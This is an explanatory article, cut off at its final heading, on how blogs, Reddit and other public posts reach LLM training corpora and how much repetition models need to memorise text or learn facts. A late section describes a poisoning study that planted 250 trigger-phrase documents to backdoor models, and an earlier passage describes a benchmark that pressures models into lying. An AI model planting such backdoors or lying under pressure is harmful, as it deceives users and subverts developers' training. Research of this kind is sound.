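# How public posts and curated truthful text shape what AI models learn

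## The question, and how a model learns from text

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Good prediction takes an enormous amount of text, since most sequences of even three or four words are rare. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, credit the internet with supplying it, as people wrote blog posts, commented on social media, uploaded digitized books and updated Wikipedia. Much of that writing is now in training corpora, the bodies of text from which models learn. Axios' *How we all became AI's brain donors* (2023) reports that the Washington Post found more than half a million personal blogs in a public corpus widely used at the time, making up 3.8% of the text. Posts on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were missing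 because those companies had kept access to themselves.

Anyone who publishes online can ask whether public posts change the answers an AI model gives or the values it shows. These posts include opinions, arguments and personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, including whatever that person posts under a name or a traceable account. Some people already write with AI readers in mind, hoping to have this effect.

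The other question is whether the people who build models can improve them with truthful text. Builders rarely train on raw web text. They usually train on text that has been through curation, which is any deliberate choice of training text, whether by removing, weighting, rewriting, labelling or adding it. Curation might well help for reasons that have little to do with truth, so curating for truth needs its own evidence. One objection to both questions is that much public writing appears on commercial platforms that rank posts by engagement (the likes, replies, shares and viewing time a post collects), and what people say there may be a poor record of what they think.

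### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one is split into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K.

Take the sentence "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", and pretend for simplicity that each word is one token. The training program feeds the model the first word, and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The program then looks up the token that really comes next, "your", and computes a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. An algorithm then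 nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "your" would have received a little more probability. The same thing happens for "knuckles", for "causes" and for "arthritis", and then for the rest of the corpus. Written out as in *PretrainRL* (2026), the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i}; \theta)$$

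where $\mathcal{D}$ is the corpus, $x$ a text from it, $x_i$ the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ everything before that token, and $\theta$ the parameters.

This formula has no term for truth. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a hundred passages in the corpus open with "Cracking your knuckles causes", and that 70 continue with "arthritis" and 30 with "no", as in "no harm". A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 gets an average penalty of 0.61. A model that favours the medically correct answer, with 0.1 on "arthritis" and 0.9 on "no", gets 1.64. Training pushes the second model towards the first. These proportions apply only when nothing comes before the opening. After two pages of a rheumatology review they would be different, and a model can learn that too.

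*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer of this sort an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the text the model learned from. The paper distinguishes it from a failure of learning, such as answering 14812 when asked what 1241 times 123 is. Learning the corpus better should fix the multiplication error, but it won't correct the answer about knuckles if most people who write about knuckles get them wrong.

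Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on an error-free corpus would still make errors. Their central case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so a model has little to learn from if the date appears only once, in an obituary for example, whereas Einstein's birthday appears many times. From this they derive a lower bound on errors. If a fifth of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, a model that has had only next-token training should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text reasonably well. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would never err, but it would be useless at predicting text. Truthful text could therefore at most remove the falsehoods that a model copies. Preventing those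 that come from guessing about rarely mentioned facts would require some other remedy, or more text about those facts.

### What goes into each stage, and what comes out

Developers train a model in stages. The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is a useful example because the institute published the data for every stage. These models are fairly small, with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The companies behind the best-known assistants do not publish their training data, which may contain different proportions of each kind of text.

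Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76.1% of the mix, academic PDFs made up 13.6%, and code and mathematics made up nearly all the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

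The team started from 252.6 billion web documents and applied filtering, which means removing documents from a corpus by a rule or a classifier. Rules against spam, adult sites, very short or very long pages, heavy repetition and languages other than English removed 84.6% of them. Removing duplicates cut the remainder to about a quarter of its size. The team then used upsampling, which means raising the share of one kind of document. A classifier scored each page for quality, and the best pages were included as many as seven times. None of these steps checked whether a page was true. The quality score roughly measured how closely a page resembled a set of explanations and chatbot conversations that the team had picked as good examples.

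Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, the model may give the answer or more questions, because some documents are quizzes that list one question after another.

Midtraining comes next and continues next-token prediction for a shorter time, on selected or specially written text. The term is recent and has no standard definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), it reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition of any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than pretraining and more than post-training. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of its pretraining total. Developers also lower the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters, until it is close to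 zero. *ReMiT* (2026) describes this as a way to consolidate what the model has learned.

Public posts turn up here a second time, in altered form. Some 5.9% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix consists of question-and-answer cards that software generated from Reddit. Each card is a synthetic document, a training text with a model as its writer instead of a person. A mix like this also travels. The developers in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) built their own midtraining on the Olmo 3 mixture, so those Reddit cards have now gone into at least two families of models. The result of midtraining is still a base model, though one with a better grounding in whatever its developers selected for. (Olmo 3 then has a further stretch of training on long documents.)

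Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and for Olmo 3 it has three steps. The model first learns from example answers written by people or other models. Next, it learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better one. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In mathematics and code, a program can often grade the answers. By this point, training no longer rewards the model for predicting what somebody on the web would probably write. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which post-training reduced some of the errors that base models copy, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

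So if an ordinary blog post enters training at all, it mostly does so in the first stage, and two more stages follow before users see any output. An effect in a base model may shrink, disappear or survive in post-training, and only testing the finished assistant can show which of these happened.

### Reading a page at answer time

A post can also affect an answer through retrieval, without the model being trained on it. Many assistants can search the web. The model issues a query, software pastes the text of the pages it finds into the prompt, and the model predicts an answer as a continuation of the prompt. Training on a page changes $\theta$, the parameters, while retrieval changes only $x_{<i}$, the text the model is given at that moment, so the model is unchanged after the conversation ends.

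Training on a page and finding it through search differ a good deal in practice. Olmo 3's web crawl stops at 31 December 2024, so a post from the following January could not have reached the model's parameters through that crawl, but an assistant with a search tool could read the post as soon as a search engine listed it. A page found through search shares the prompt with perhaps a dozen others, while a web page in Olmo 3's pretraining mix was one of 3.15 billion. If a page is taken down, it will disappear from search before long, but a model that trained on it keeps whatever it learned.

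A chatbot's good summary of someone's blog is a popular but weak kind of evidence that the blog shaped the model. If the chatbot could search the web, it most likely just read the page. A test of what the model learned in training has to run with search switched off.

### What researchers measure

Stoltz and colleagues describe a benchmark as a set of inputs with the desired outputs and some method of scoring. On most benchmarks, accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the total. In work on truthful text, however, "accuracy" refers to two different things. One is success on factual questions, where a wrong answer usually means that the model never learned the fact. The other is resistance to common misconceptions, where the corpus may contain both the right answer and the wrong one many times.

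TruthfulQA is a test of the latter. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I don't know" and "No comment" both pass. A model could get full marks by giving either reply to every question, so they separately score whether answers are informative. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers simply right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Training a model to admit ignorance more often could therefore raise its TruthfulQA score and lower its score on most other benchmarks. Readers need to know which test was used to interpret a claim that a corpus "improved accuracy".

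Values are harder to define. As a measured quantity, the term refers to regularities in what a model does, and it need not imply that the model cares about anything. Researchers measure these regularities in several ways. They can describe scenarios and ask the model to choose an action in each. The model's misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which it picks the action its developers would not want, so the rate depends on who wrote the scenarios. Researchers can also ask for the model's opinions, as a pollster would, or give it a task and observe how it behaves.

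Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, take the last approach to honesty, and their method shows why values and accuracy do not always go together. They first pressure the model with a request that a false figure would serve, for example a false US poverty rate for 2020, and record what it states. Then they ask the model about the same fact three times in a neutral way. If the answers are consistent, they treat the answer as the model's belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth (11.4% in this case), and honesty by comparing the statement with the belief. A model that believes the rate was 15% and says so under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. If it believes 11.4% but writes 4% in a press release, it is lying, even though its belief is accurate. They put evasive replies in a separate category and do not count them as lies.

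Ren and colleagues distinguish between capabilities (a model's knowledge and abilities) and propensities (what it tends to do in given conditions). A corpus full of correct statistics can affect a model's belief about the poverty rate, but it has no obvious effect on what the model writes when somebody wants a lower number. Training against lying could bring a model's statements into line with its beliefs while leaving its mistaken beliefs unchanged. Even two measures of a model's values can disagree. When asked for its opinion, a model may well answer that lying to the public is wrong, because most people would, and then write the press release anyway.

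## Which public posts reach a training corpus

Suppose a woman wants her town to close its centre to cars, and says so in a post on her blog, a long comment on Reddit, and a public post on Facebook. These texts have very different chances of reaching a training corpus. The blog post is the easiest to collect. The Reddit comment has to meet rules about length and votes, and hardly anyone except Meta, Facebook's owner, can use the Facebook post.

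The route from public post to training corpus is easiest to follow in Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens of English text from the institute that later built Olmo 3. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) published the corpus along with the tools and rules that produced it. Other developers commonly use the same kinds of steps but set their rules differently, so Dolma's percentages describe only Dolma.

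### Getting collected

Dolma's web pages come from Common Crawl, whose crawler (a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds) has saved more than 250 billion pages since 2007. Common Crawl stores these pages in snapshots, each from a new pass over the web, and Soldaini and colleagues used 25 snapshots from 2020 to 2023. The crawler can save any blog post that is open to the public and linked from a page it visits, probably without the writer knowing.

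A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a small text file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. The list also has to name the right crawlers, because AI companies run their own and a rule against Common Crawl's crawler doesn't apply to them. The file only affects future visits, so if the blogger had added a rule in 2024, her older posts would still be in the snapshots that went into Dolma.

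Dolma's Reddit text came from Pushshift, a third-party archive, and covers posts and comments from December 2005 to March 2023. Reddit has since begun charging for this kind of access, which lets licensed developers get its content without crawling the site. By mid-2024, the company had made deals with OpenAI and Google and insisted that commercial users needed its approval to take content in bulk, according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*.

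Reddit votes can also determine whether pages on other sites enter a training corpus. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes WebText, a 2019 corpus whose builders worked from 45 million web pages linked on Reddit and required at least three upvotes for each link. A blog post that nobody shared on Reddit was therefore left out, even if it was as good as one that a few users had upvoted.

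A crawler without an account usually can't read the Facebook post, because it receives a login form instead of the text. Meta doesn't need to crawl the post, since it already has it in its own database. The text of a post behind a login can still reach others if somebody quotes it on an open page or researchers share it in a collection of platform text. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) got training data by taking 1 million Twitter (now X) posts from a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and data.

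### What cleaning removes

Dolma's team first ran software that guesses each page's language and dropped everything that did not look like English, which was 61.7% of the data by size. If the woman blogs in Portuguese, this step removes her post. A saved web page also contains menus, sidebars and cookie notices, so the same software deleted paragraphs that recur across many pages, mostly headers and navigation. Together these two steps removed 84.2% of the Common Crawl data.

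The next step removed duplicates. Of the remaining documents, 53.2% shared a web address with another document, usually because the crawler had visited the same page again for a later snapshot. Of the documents left after that, 14.9% were empty or exact copies of another. One copy of each duplicated document stays, so this step doesn't remove a writer's post entirely. But if she corrected a mistake in her post in 2022, the corpus may contain the uncorrected version from 2021.

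The next rules filtered the text itself, and one deleted every paragraph that did not end in punctuation. This removed stray buttons and captions, but also list items without a full stop. Another rule removed single sentences that a classifier scored as hateful or sexual, so a post can reach the corpus with parts missing. Soldaini and colleagues cite research in which existing methods for detecting toxic language discriminated against minority groups, so this rule probably affects some groups more than others.

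How strict these rules are depends partly on how much text a developer needs, so the same blog post might be kept for one corpus and left out of another. Soldaini and colleagues tested two thresholds for the hate and sexual-content filter on models of 1.2 billion parameters. The strict one removed 29.1 to 34.9% of the data and generally gave better benchmark scores; the lenient one removed 5.5 to 7.3%. They chose the lenient one because the strict one would have left them short of tokens. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens, roughly twice what the South Korean company had the budget to train on. The company therefore raised its standards and left much of the pool unused.

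Reddit comments face tougher rules than web pages do. In Dolma, a comment had to be at least 500 characters long, about 80 or 90 words, which excluded the quick replies that fill most threads. It also needed a score of at least three, counted as upvotes minus downvotes. Soldaini and colleagues justify this rule by noting that low scores are more common deep inside a thread and on content that tends to set off emotionally charged arguments. The rule favours comments that other users liked, so a case against cars posted in a forum for car enthusiasts will probably fail it, however well argued. The team also discarded anything that its author had deleted or a moderator had removed, and everything from 26,123 forums that were banned or mostly unsuitable for minors or workplaces.

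A comment that passes is separated from its conversation. The team compared three ways of presenting Reddit threads to a 1.2-billion-parameter model: whole threads as single documents, partial threads as dialogues, and every post and comment by itself. They adopted the last because it gave the best benchmark results. So if the woman's comment was a point-by-point reply to a shopkeeper, the model trains on her reply without what the shopkeeper wrote. This may matter little for learning English or facts about traffic, but it seems a real loss for learning who disagrees with whom and why, which the benchmarks in that comparison did not measure.

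### What happens to personal information

Dolma's team looked for three kinds of personal information: email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify a device on the internet. They searched for fixed patterns of characters because software that uses context would have been too slow for a corpus of this size. On web pages with up to five matches, they replaced each match with a placeholder, and they deleted pages with more than five. On Reddit they deleted any comment with a match, including the woman's if she ended it with the campaign's email address.

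Masking affected 0.02% of web documents, and deletion affected 0.001%. Applied to the 3.7 billion web documents in the finished corpus, that would be about 750,000 masked pages and 37,000 deleted ones. These figures count only what the patterns caught, so they are minimums. The patterns also miss most of what identifies people. A post that gives a woman's full name, her street, her asthma and her view of the mayor contains no match.

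If her blog prints the same byline under every post, Dolma's last round of deduplication treats the byline as repeated text and deletes the repetitions, so most of her posts would reach the model unsigned. Her name stays if she puts it in a sentence. Details like this can affect whether future models recognise a writer, which some writers hope for and others fear.

SK Telecom masks emails, phone numbers and similar identifiers in the text it collects itself. It leaves public datasets as they are, on the grounds that their publishers have already dealt with personal information. Such datasets make up most of its English web text. If one publisher masks its data poorly, the personal information it missed can end up in the models of many developers who don't recheck the data.

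*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion web images with accompanying text, and finds that it contains personal information. It also examines how US state privacy laws and data protection laws elsewhere might apply to developers who build on the dataset and to companies that later use their models. Because the audit covers images and captions, it can't establish how often personal information appears in data from blogs or forums, but it is evidence against assuming that a public dataset has been cleaned.

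A signed opinion is also personal data, and none of these masks removes it. A model trained on such a passage may or may not be able to repeat it word for word.

### How much of a corpus people's posts make up

Dolma's composition, from the counts that Soldaini and colleagues give, was as follows.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 2,479 | 81.0% |
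| GitHub code | 411 | 13.4% |
| Reddit | 89 | 2.9% |
| Academic papers | 70 | 2.3% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 6.0 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4.3 | 0.1% |

Reddit supplies 2.9% of Dolma's tokens, about twenty times as much text as Wikipedia. Its share of documents is higher, at 8.6%, because comments are short. These figures leave out most user-generated text, since blogs and most other forums are somewhere in the 81% from Common Crawl, where Dolma doesn't count them separately. If personal blogs made up 3.8% of Dolma's web pages, the share that the Washington Post found in another web corpus, they would come to about 94 billion tokens, slightly more than Reddit. This is only a guess at the scale, because nobody has shown that the two corpora have the same share of blogs.

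Xing and colleagues calculate that social and user-generated text makes up about 17.24% of The Pile, an 825-gigabyte corpus from 2020 with 22 parts. This share is much larger than Dolma's, but it covers several kinds of source, while Dolma's covers only Reddit. The Pile is also much smaller than Dolma. Soldaini and colleagues put it at 387 billion tokens, so 17% would be about 67 billion, less than Dolma takes from Reddit alone. Xing and colleagues say their figure is not an estimate for commercial models. They also cite earlier work that puts Twitter's output at about 500 million posts a day, but add that this does not establish how many of those posts end up in training.

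A source's share of the corpus is also an average over training, and it can differ between stages. SK Telecom started from 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text. It used 3.68 trillion of them in the first stage of pretraining, where "online communities" was one of 26 topics. It used 0.22 trillion in the second stage, where it tightened its quality scoring and sorted pages into 14 academic and professional fields. An ordinary blog post about parking has a fair chance of getting into the broad early mix but a poor chance of getting into the small, selective mix near the end. Olmo 3's Reddit cards show that ordinary posts can still appear late in training if a developer rewrites them into something more useful.

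### What developers disclose

Such figures are usually unavailable for a particular model. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) examined 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is one release or several variants that share their documentation. They scored each entry on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining from an existing scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. ChatGPT proposed the scores, and both researchers then checked all of them against the documents. The second check started from the existing scores, so the study doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree.

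The average score was 8.90 out of 24, and the median was 6. The 27 entries whose developers had released the model's parameters but little else averaged 5.19. The other 14, which came with substantial access to training data and code, averaged 16.07. The gap is partly a result of the method, because openness about data and code earned points and also determined the groups.

The details matter more here than the totals. Only three of the 41 entries met the criterion on composition by domain, which is the closest of the 24 to the question of how much user-generated text a corpus contains. All three belonged to the more open group. Among the 27 others, 23 gave the size of the corpus in enough detail, but only five explained adequately how the developer had acquired the text. Readers of these reports learn how much a model has read, and very little about whose writing it was. (A failed criterion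 means that the documents fell short of the requirement. Some of them contained part of the answer.)

Disclosure is not steadily improving either. Islam and Zaman compared successive releases within model families and found that scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the sampling proportion for each. Later Llama reports have nothing equivalent, and the family's score fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

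This sample favours more open developers, because it contains only models that anyone can download and excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude. Soldaini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the developers of closed models disclosed little or nothing about their data, sometimes not even its size. The share of user-generated text in the training data of the best-known assistants is therefore unknown, and an estimate based on Dolma or The Pile would rest on the untested assumption that closed developers choose their text in a similar way.

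### Who can object, and what an objection changes

Most people who post on a platform have already agreed to terms that let its owner reuse their text. In 2024, after Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI, some contributors tried to delete their old answers. The company suspended their accounts, ABC News reports, because its terms made all contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". Its chief executive put the number of protesters in the low hundreds, on a site with 100 million users. Reddit did not punish users who deleted their comments or overwrote them with gibberish, but the protests there also had little effect. Dolma's copy of Reddit ends in March 2023, so later deletions did not affect it.

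Users in the United States depend largely on the settings a company chooses to offer. ABC News reported in 2024 that the country had no national law protecting online privacy, and that Meta was probably already training on public posts there. Regulators elsewhere had more power. In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority banned Meta from training on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,820) for each day Meta failed to comply. It lifted the ban about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them object. In Europe, Meta had paused its plans just before they were due to start.

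That pause lasted until May 2025, when Meta began to use the public posts and comments of adults in the EU and offered an objection form. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the EU, had asked for changes, including clearer notices and an easier form, and did not block the revised plan. A German consumer organisation sought an injunction from the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. The court refused, accepting in its preliminary ruling that Meta could rely on its "legitimate interest", a ground in EU law for processing personal data without consent. Under this approach, Meta can use people's public posts unless they find the form and object.

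X and LinkedIn both train AI on users' posts and offer an opt-out. The terms X introduced in November 2024 allow this training, and a setting lets users keep their posts out of training for Grok, the assistant available on X. Earlier that year, the Irish regulator had taken X to court over European users' posts, and X gave up using the posts it had collected between May and August. In November 2025, LinkedIn extended its AI training to members in the EU and the UK. It turned the setting on by default and told members that opting out would not affect training that had already taken place.

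LinkedIn's caveat holds for the others too, because a trained model doesn't store each post as a separate entry that a company could delete. The reliable way to remove a post's influence would be to retrain the model without it, which an ordinary opt-out does not require. Soldaini and colleagues promised tools for requesting removal from Dolma, but because the corpus is open, a removed post remains in any copies that others have already downloaded. If the woman with the views on traffic lives in the EU, an objection before Meta's first European training run should have kept her Facebook post out of that run. An objection a year later could only affect later models, and neither objection would cover her blog.

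## How much one person's writing can change a model

If the woman's case against cars does get into a training corpus, a model might later repeat one of her sentences word for word. It might learn a fact she reported, such as how many cars cross the market square in an hour. Or its answers might favour car-free town centres in general slightly more. These effects need very different amounts of text, and researchers know least about the last one.

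### Repeating a passage word for word

Researchers test whether a model has memorised a passage by giving it the opening and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the opening and the continuation are commonly 50 tokens each, or around 40 words.

Some of the best counts of how many copies a model needs to memorize a text come from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers inserted book passages, Wikipedia articles, biographies and other texts into a web pretraining corpus, and randomly varied how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. They trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens began to recall Wikipedia passages exactly at 16 copies. At four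 copies it could not recite them, but it gave their tokens a measurably higher probability than it would have without training on them.

Sixteen is not a constant. The 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the smaller one at the same number of copies, and spreading the same copies through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion weakened recall on nearly every test. Timing mattered too. Models that saw the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had lost them by the end, while models that saw them only in the last quarter recalled more than usual. (Timing is not settled, though. *Apertus* (2025) has a hint of the opposite, with passages from the first 9 trillion tokens apparently better remembered than passages from the next 3 trillion.)

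Models memorise a text better when training includes more copies of it, but each extra copy adds less. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) confirms earlier findings that memorisation rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of repetitions, so going from 10 copies to 20 adds about as much as going from 100 to 200. Repetition does not guarantee recall. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses a comparison group of texts that occurred more than five times in training but that the finished models could not continue for 32 tokens.

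Developers can also reduce memorisation. One method excludes the same tokens from the training loss each time a passage appears, so the model is never trained to reproduce the complete sequence. The *Apertus* models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained with a similar method and showed no word-for-word memorisation of inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures.

A model is therefore very unlikely to reproduce word for word a blog post that appears once in a corpus of trillions of tokens. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, calls the threat overstated, particularly for text that appeared fewer than four times in pretraining.

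The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can complete a text that it never saw in that exact form. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took 1,000 sequences that an existing model could recite, removed every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model of 1.5 billion parameters. The new model still completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word. Software licences and other boilerplate were common among the memorised texts, so it had presumably seen many near-copies. If a chatbot finishes the woman's sentence about reclaiming the streets for people, it may have learned the phrase from other campaigners.

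### Learning a fact

A fact can appear in many wordings, so the relevant count is how often the corpus states it in any wording. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that when invented facts were added to the training data of models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. The paper cites earlier work with artificial texts in which 1,000 exposures gave nearly perfect recall, and studies of natural text that found much slower learning. Part of that gap may arise because studies of natural text often count every mention of a person, including those that leave out the fact.

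Bordt and Pawelczyk adjusted the number of exposures according to the model's progress. Every 1,000 training steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to certain facts about invented entities, then added more or fewer texts about them to the next stretch of training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. By the end, the program had inserted 26 million tokens to teach the contents of four texts, or about 6.5 million per text, and the model answered 25% of the related questions correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution that a small OpenAI model wrote the inserted texts, which may make them less informative than natural ones, and that the varying number of exposures makes the total only a rough estimate.

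Models seem to need far fewer copies of a fact in other tests, mainly because those tests give them more help. With 16 copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-parameter *Hubble* model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate at filling in a missing detail when the prompt supplied most of the others. Its accuracy dropped a good deal when the prompt contained only the person's name, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. When biographies were repeated many times, a model trained on paraphrases of each one answered name-only questions better than a model trained on identical copies. A model should therefore learn a fact better from ten people who report it in their own words than from ten sites that copy one post.

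Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that small models can fail to learn obscure facts even after many repetitions. They mixed short biographies of invented people into web text and trained small models on the mixture. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model with 70 million parameters had learned almost none of them after training on each one about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters did no better after training on each one about 200 times. Accuracy rose steeply once biographies exceeded a certain share of the mixture.

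Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and, like somebody packing a knapsack, fills it with whatever is worth most. Storing a fact lowers the prediction penalty each time the fact comes up, so its worth depends on its frequency. The same capacity could instead go to general patterns in web text. A small model has many useful patterns left to learn, and a rare fact is not worth the room. A larger model has already learned most of them, so the next pattern is worth less, and at some point the rare fact becomes the better use of space. From this they derive a threshold frequency below which a model does not learn a fact:

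$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $M$ is the model's capacity, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly the penalty on web text falls as models grow. In their experiments, the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in three families of released models, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often the web mentions something.

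The threshold is a rate, so the amount of writing needed to reach it depends on how much other text there is. Stating facts briefly also helps. The researchers restated the key facts of real Wikipedia biographies as short entries with a name, a birth date and an occupation. When they added these to the originals without changing the mixture's overall proportions, a 410-million-parameter model learned up to 20 times as many facts. The woman would probably do better to state her traffic count in one plain sentence in many posts than to include it as a detail in a long essay.

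These models are much smaller than current commercial ones, so the exact thresholds do not carry over, and real facts follow less regular patterns than invented ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency strongly predicts recall in the Olmo family, whereas *LMEnt* (2025) finds that models learn some facts with one to ten mentions and forget others with more than a thousand. Models also seem to have particular trouble learning about a subject in later training when they have no prior knowledge of it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) finds that models in continued pretraining learned little or nothing new about people and places that earlier training had rarely mentioned.

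### One writer's share of a corpus

To put one person's writing on this scale, assume a prolific writer with 4 million tokens online, which is about 3 million words or 2,000 long posts. Assume too that every post survives filtering and appears once in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size that Wei and colleagues give for Meta's Llama 3. The writer's share is

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{6}}{15 \times 10^{12}} = \frac{1}{3{,}750{,}000}$$

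One per cent of the corpus would be 150 billion tokens, the output of 37,500 such writers. Olmo 3's developers included the best pages up to seven times. If all of one writer's pages were included seven times, the writer's share would rise to about 1 in 536,000. For *Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, Gero, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 North American writers and found that the writers struggled to make sense of a contribution this small.

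The calculation is correct, but for many subjects her share of the whole corpus is the wrong measure of her influence, because a model's predictions depend on the text that comes before them. When that text is about a town's plan to close its centre to cars, billions of tokens about football and tax returns have little effect on the prediction. Suppose the corpus has 50,000 tokens on this plan and the woman wrote 40,000 of them. Her posts on it make up 1 part in 375 million of the corpus, but 80% of the text the model can learn about the plan from. If the corpus has 5 billion tokens on traffic policy in general, her posts make up 1 part in 125,000 of those.

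The same imbalance can occur across a whole language. A publisher that supplies very little of a corpus can still be a major source for questions asked in a language with little text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

A writer who supplies most of the text on a subject still has no influence if the model does not learn the subject at all. A plan that comes up in thirty posts may fall below the threshold that Gu and colleagues describe, in which case the model will guess from what it learned about other towns. The writers with the best chance of changing a model are those who write most of the text on a subject that other people mention fairly often but don't write much about.

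### What planted documents can do

Research on attacks suggests that a few hundred documents can be enough to teach a model a specific behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who publishes documents in the hope that developers will train on them. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack succeeds if the trained model produces gibberish after the trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise.

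They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more data for the larger ones. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250 it worked on every size of model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The writer in the calculation above has published more than nine times that many tokens.

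This is hard to reconcile with *Hubble*, where a larger corpus diluted the inserted texts. Model size cannot fully explain the difference. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, model size grew along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples, but they got similar results when they trained their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data. The kind of learning probably matters too. All 250 documents teach one simple rule, to write nonsense after a certain phrase, whereas reciting a passage from a book requires storing a long, specific sequence.

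The main reason not to apply the number to opinions is that opinions compete with other text. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so gibberish follows it in every training example that contains it, but on a contested question a great deal of other text supports a different answer. In the invented corpus from earlier, 70 of 100 passages said that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and 30 said it doesn't. Adding 250 passages that say it doesn't would raise that answer's share from 30% to 80%. If the corpus had a million passages in the same proportions, the same 250 would raise it from 30% to 30.02%.

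An opinion also has to show up in answers to questions that people phrase in many ways, while the attacker needs a response to only one exact string. When the researchers taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training on clean text gradually eroded the behaviour. They did not test whether such effects survive realistic post-training, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Their result is good evidence that text can affect a model even when it makes up a tiny share of the corpus. It applies best to a writer who coins a term or is alone in discussing something, and hardly at all to another essay on a widely discussed subject such as abortion or God.

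### Shifting opinions

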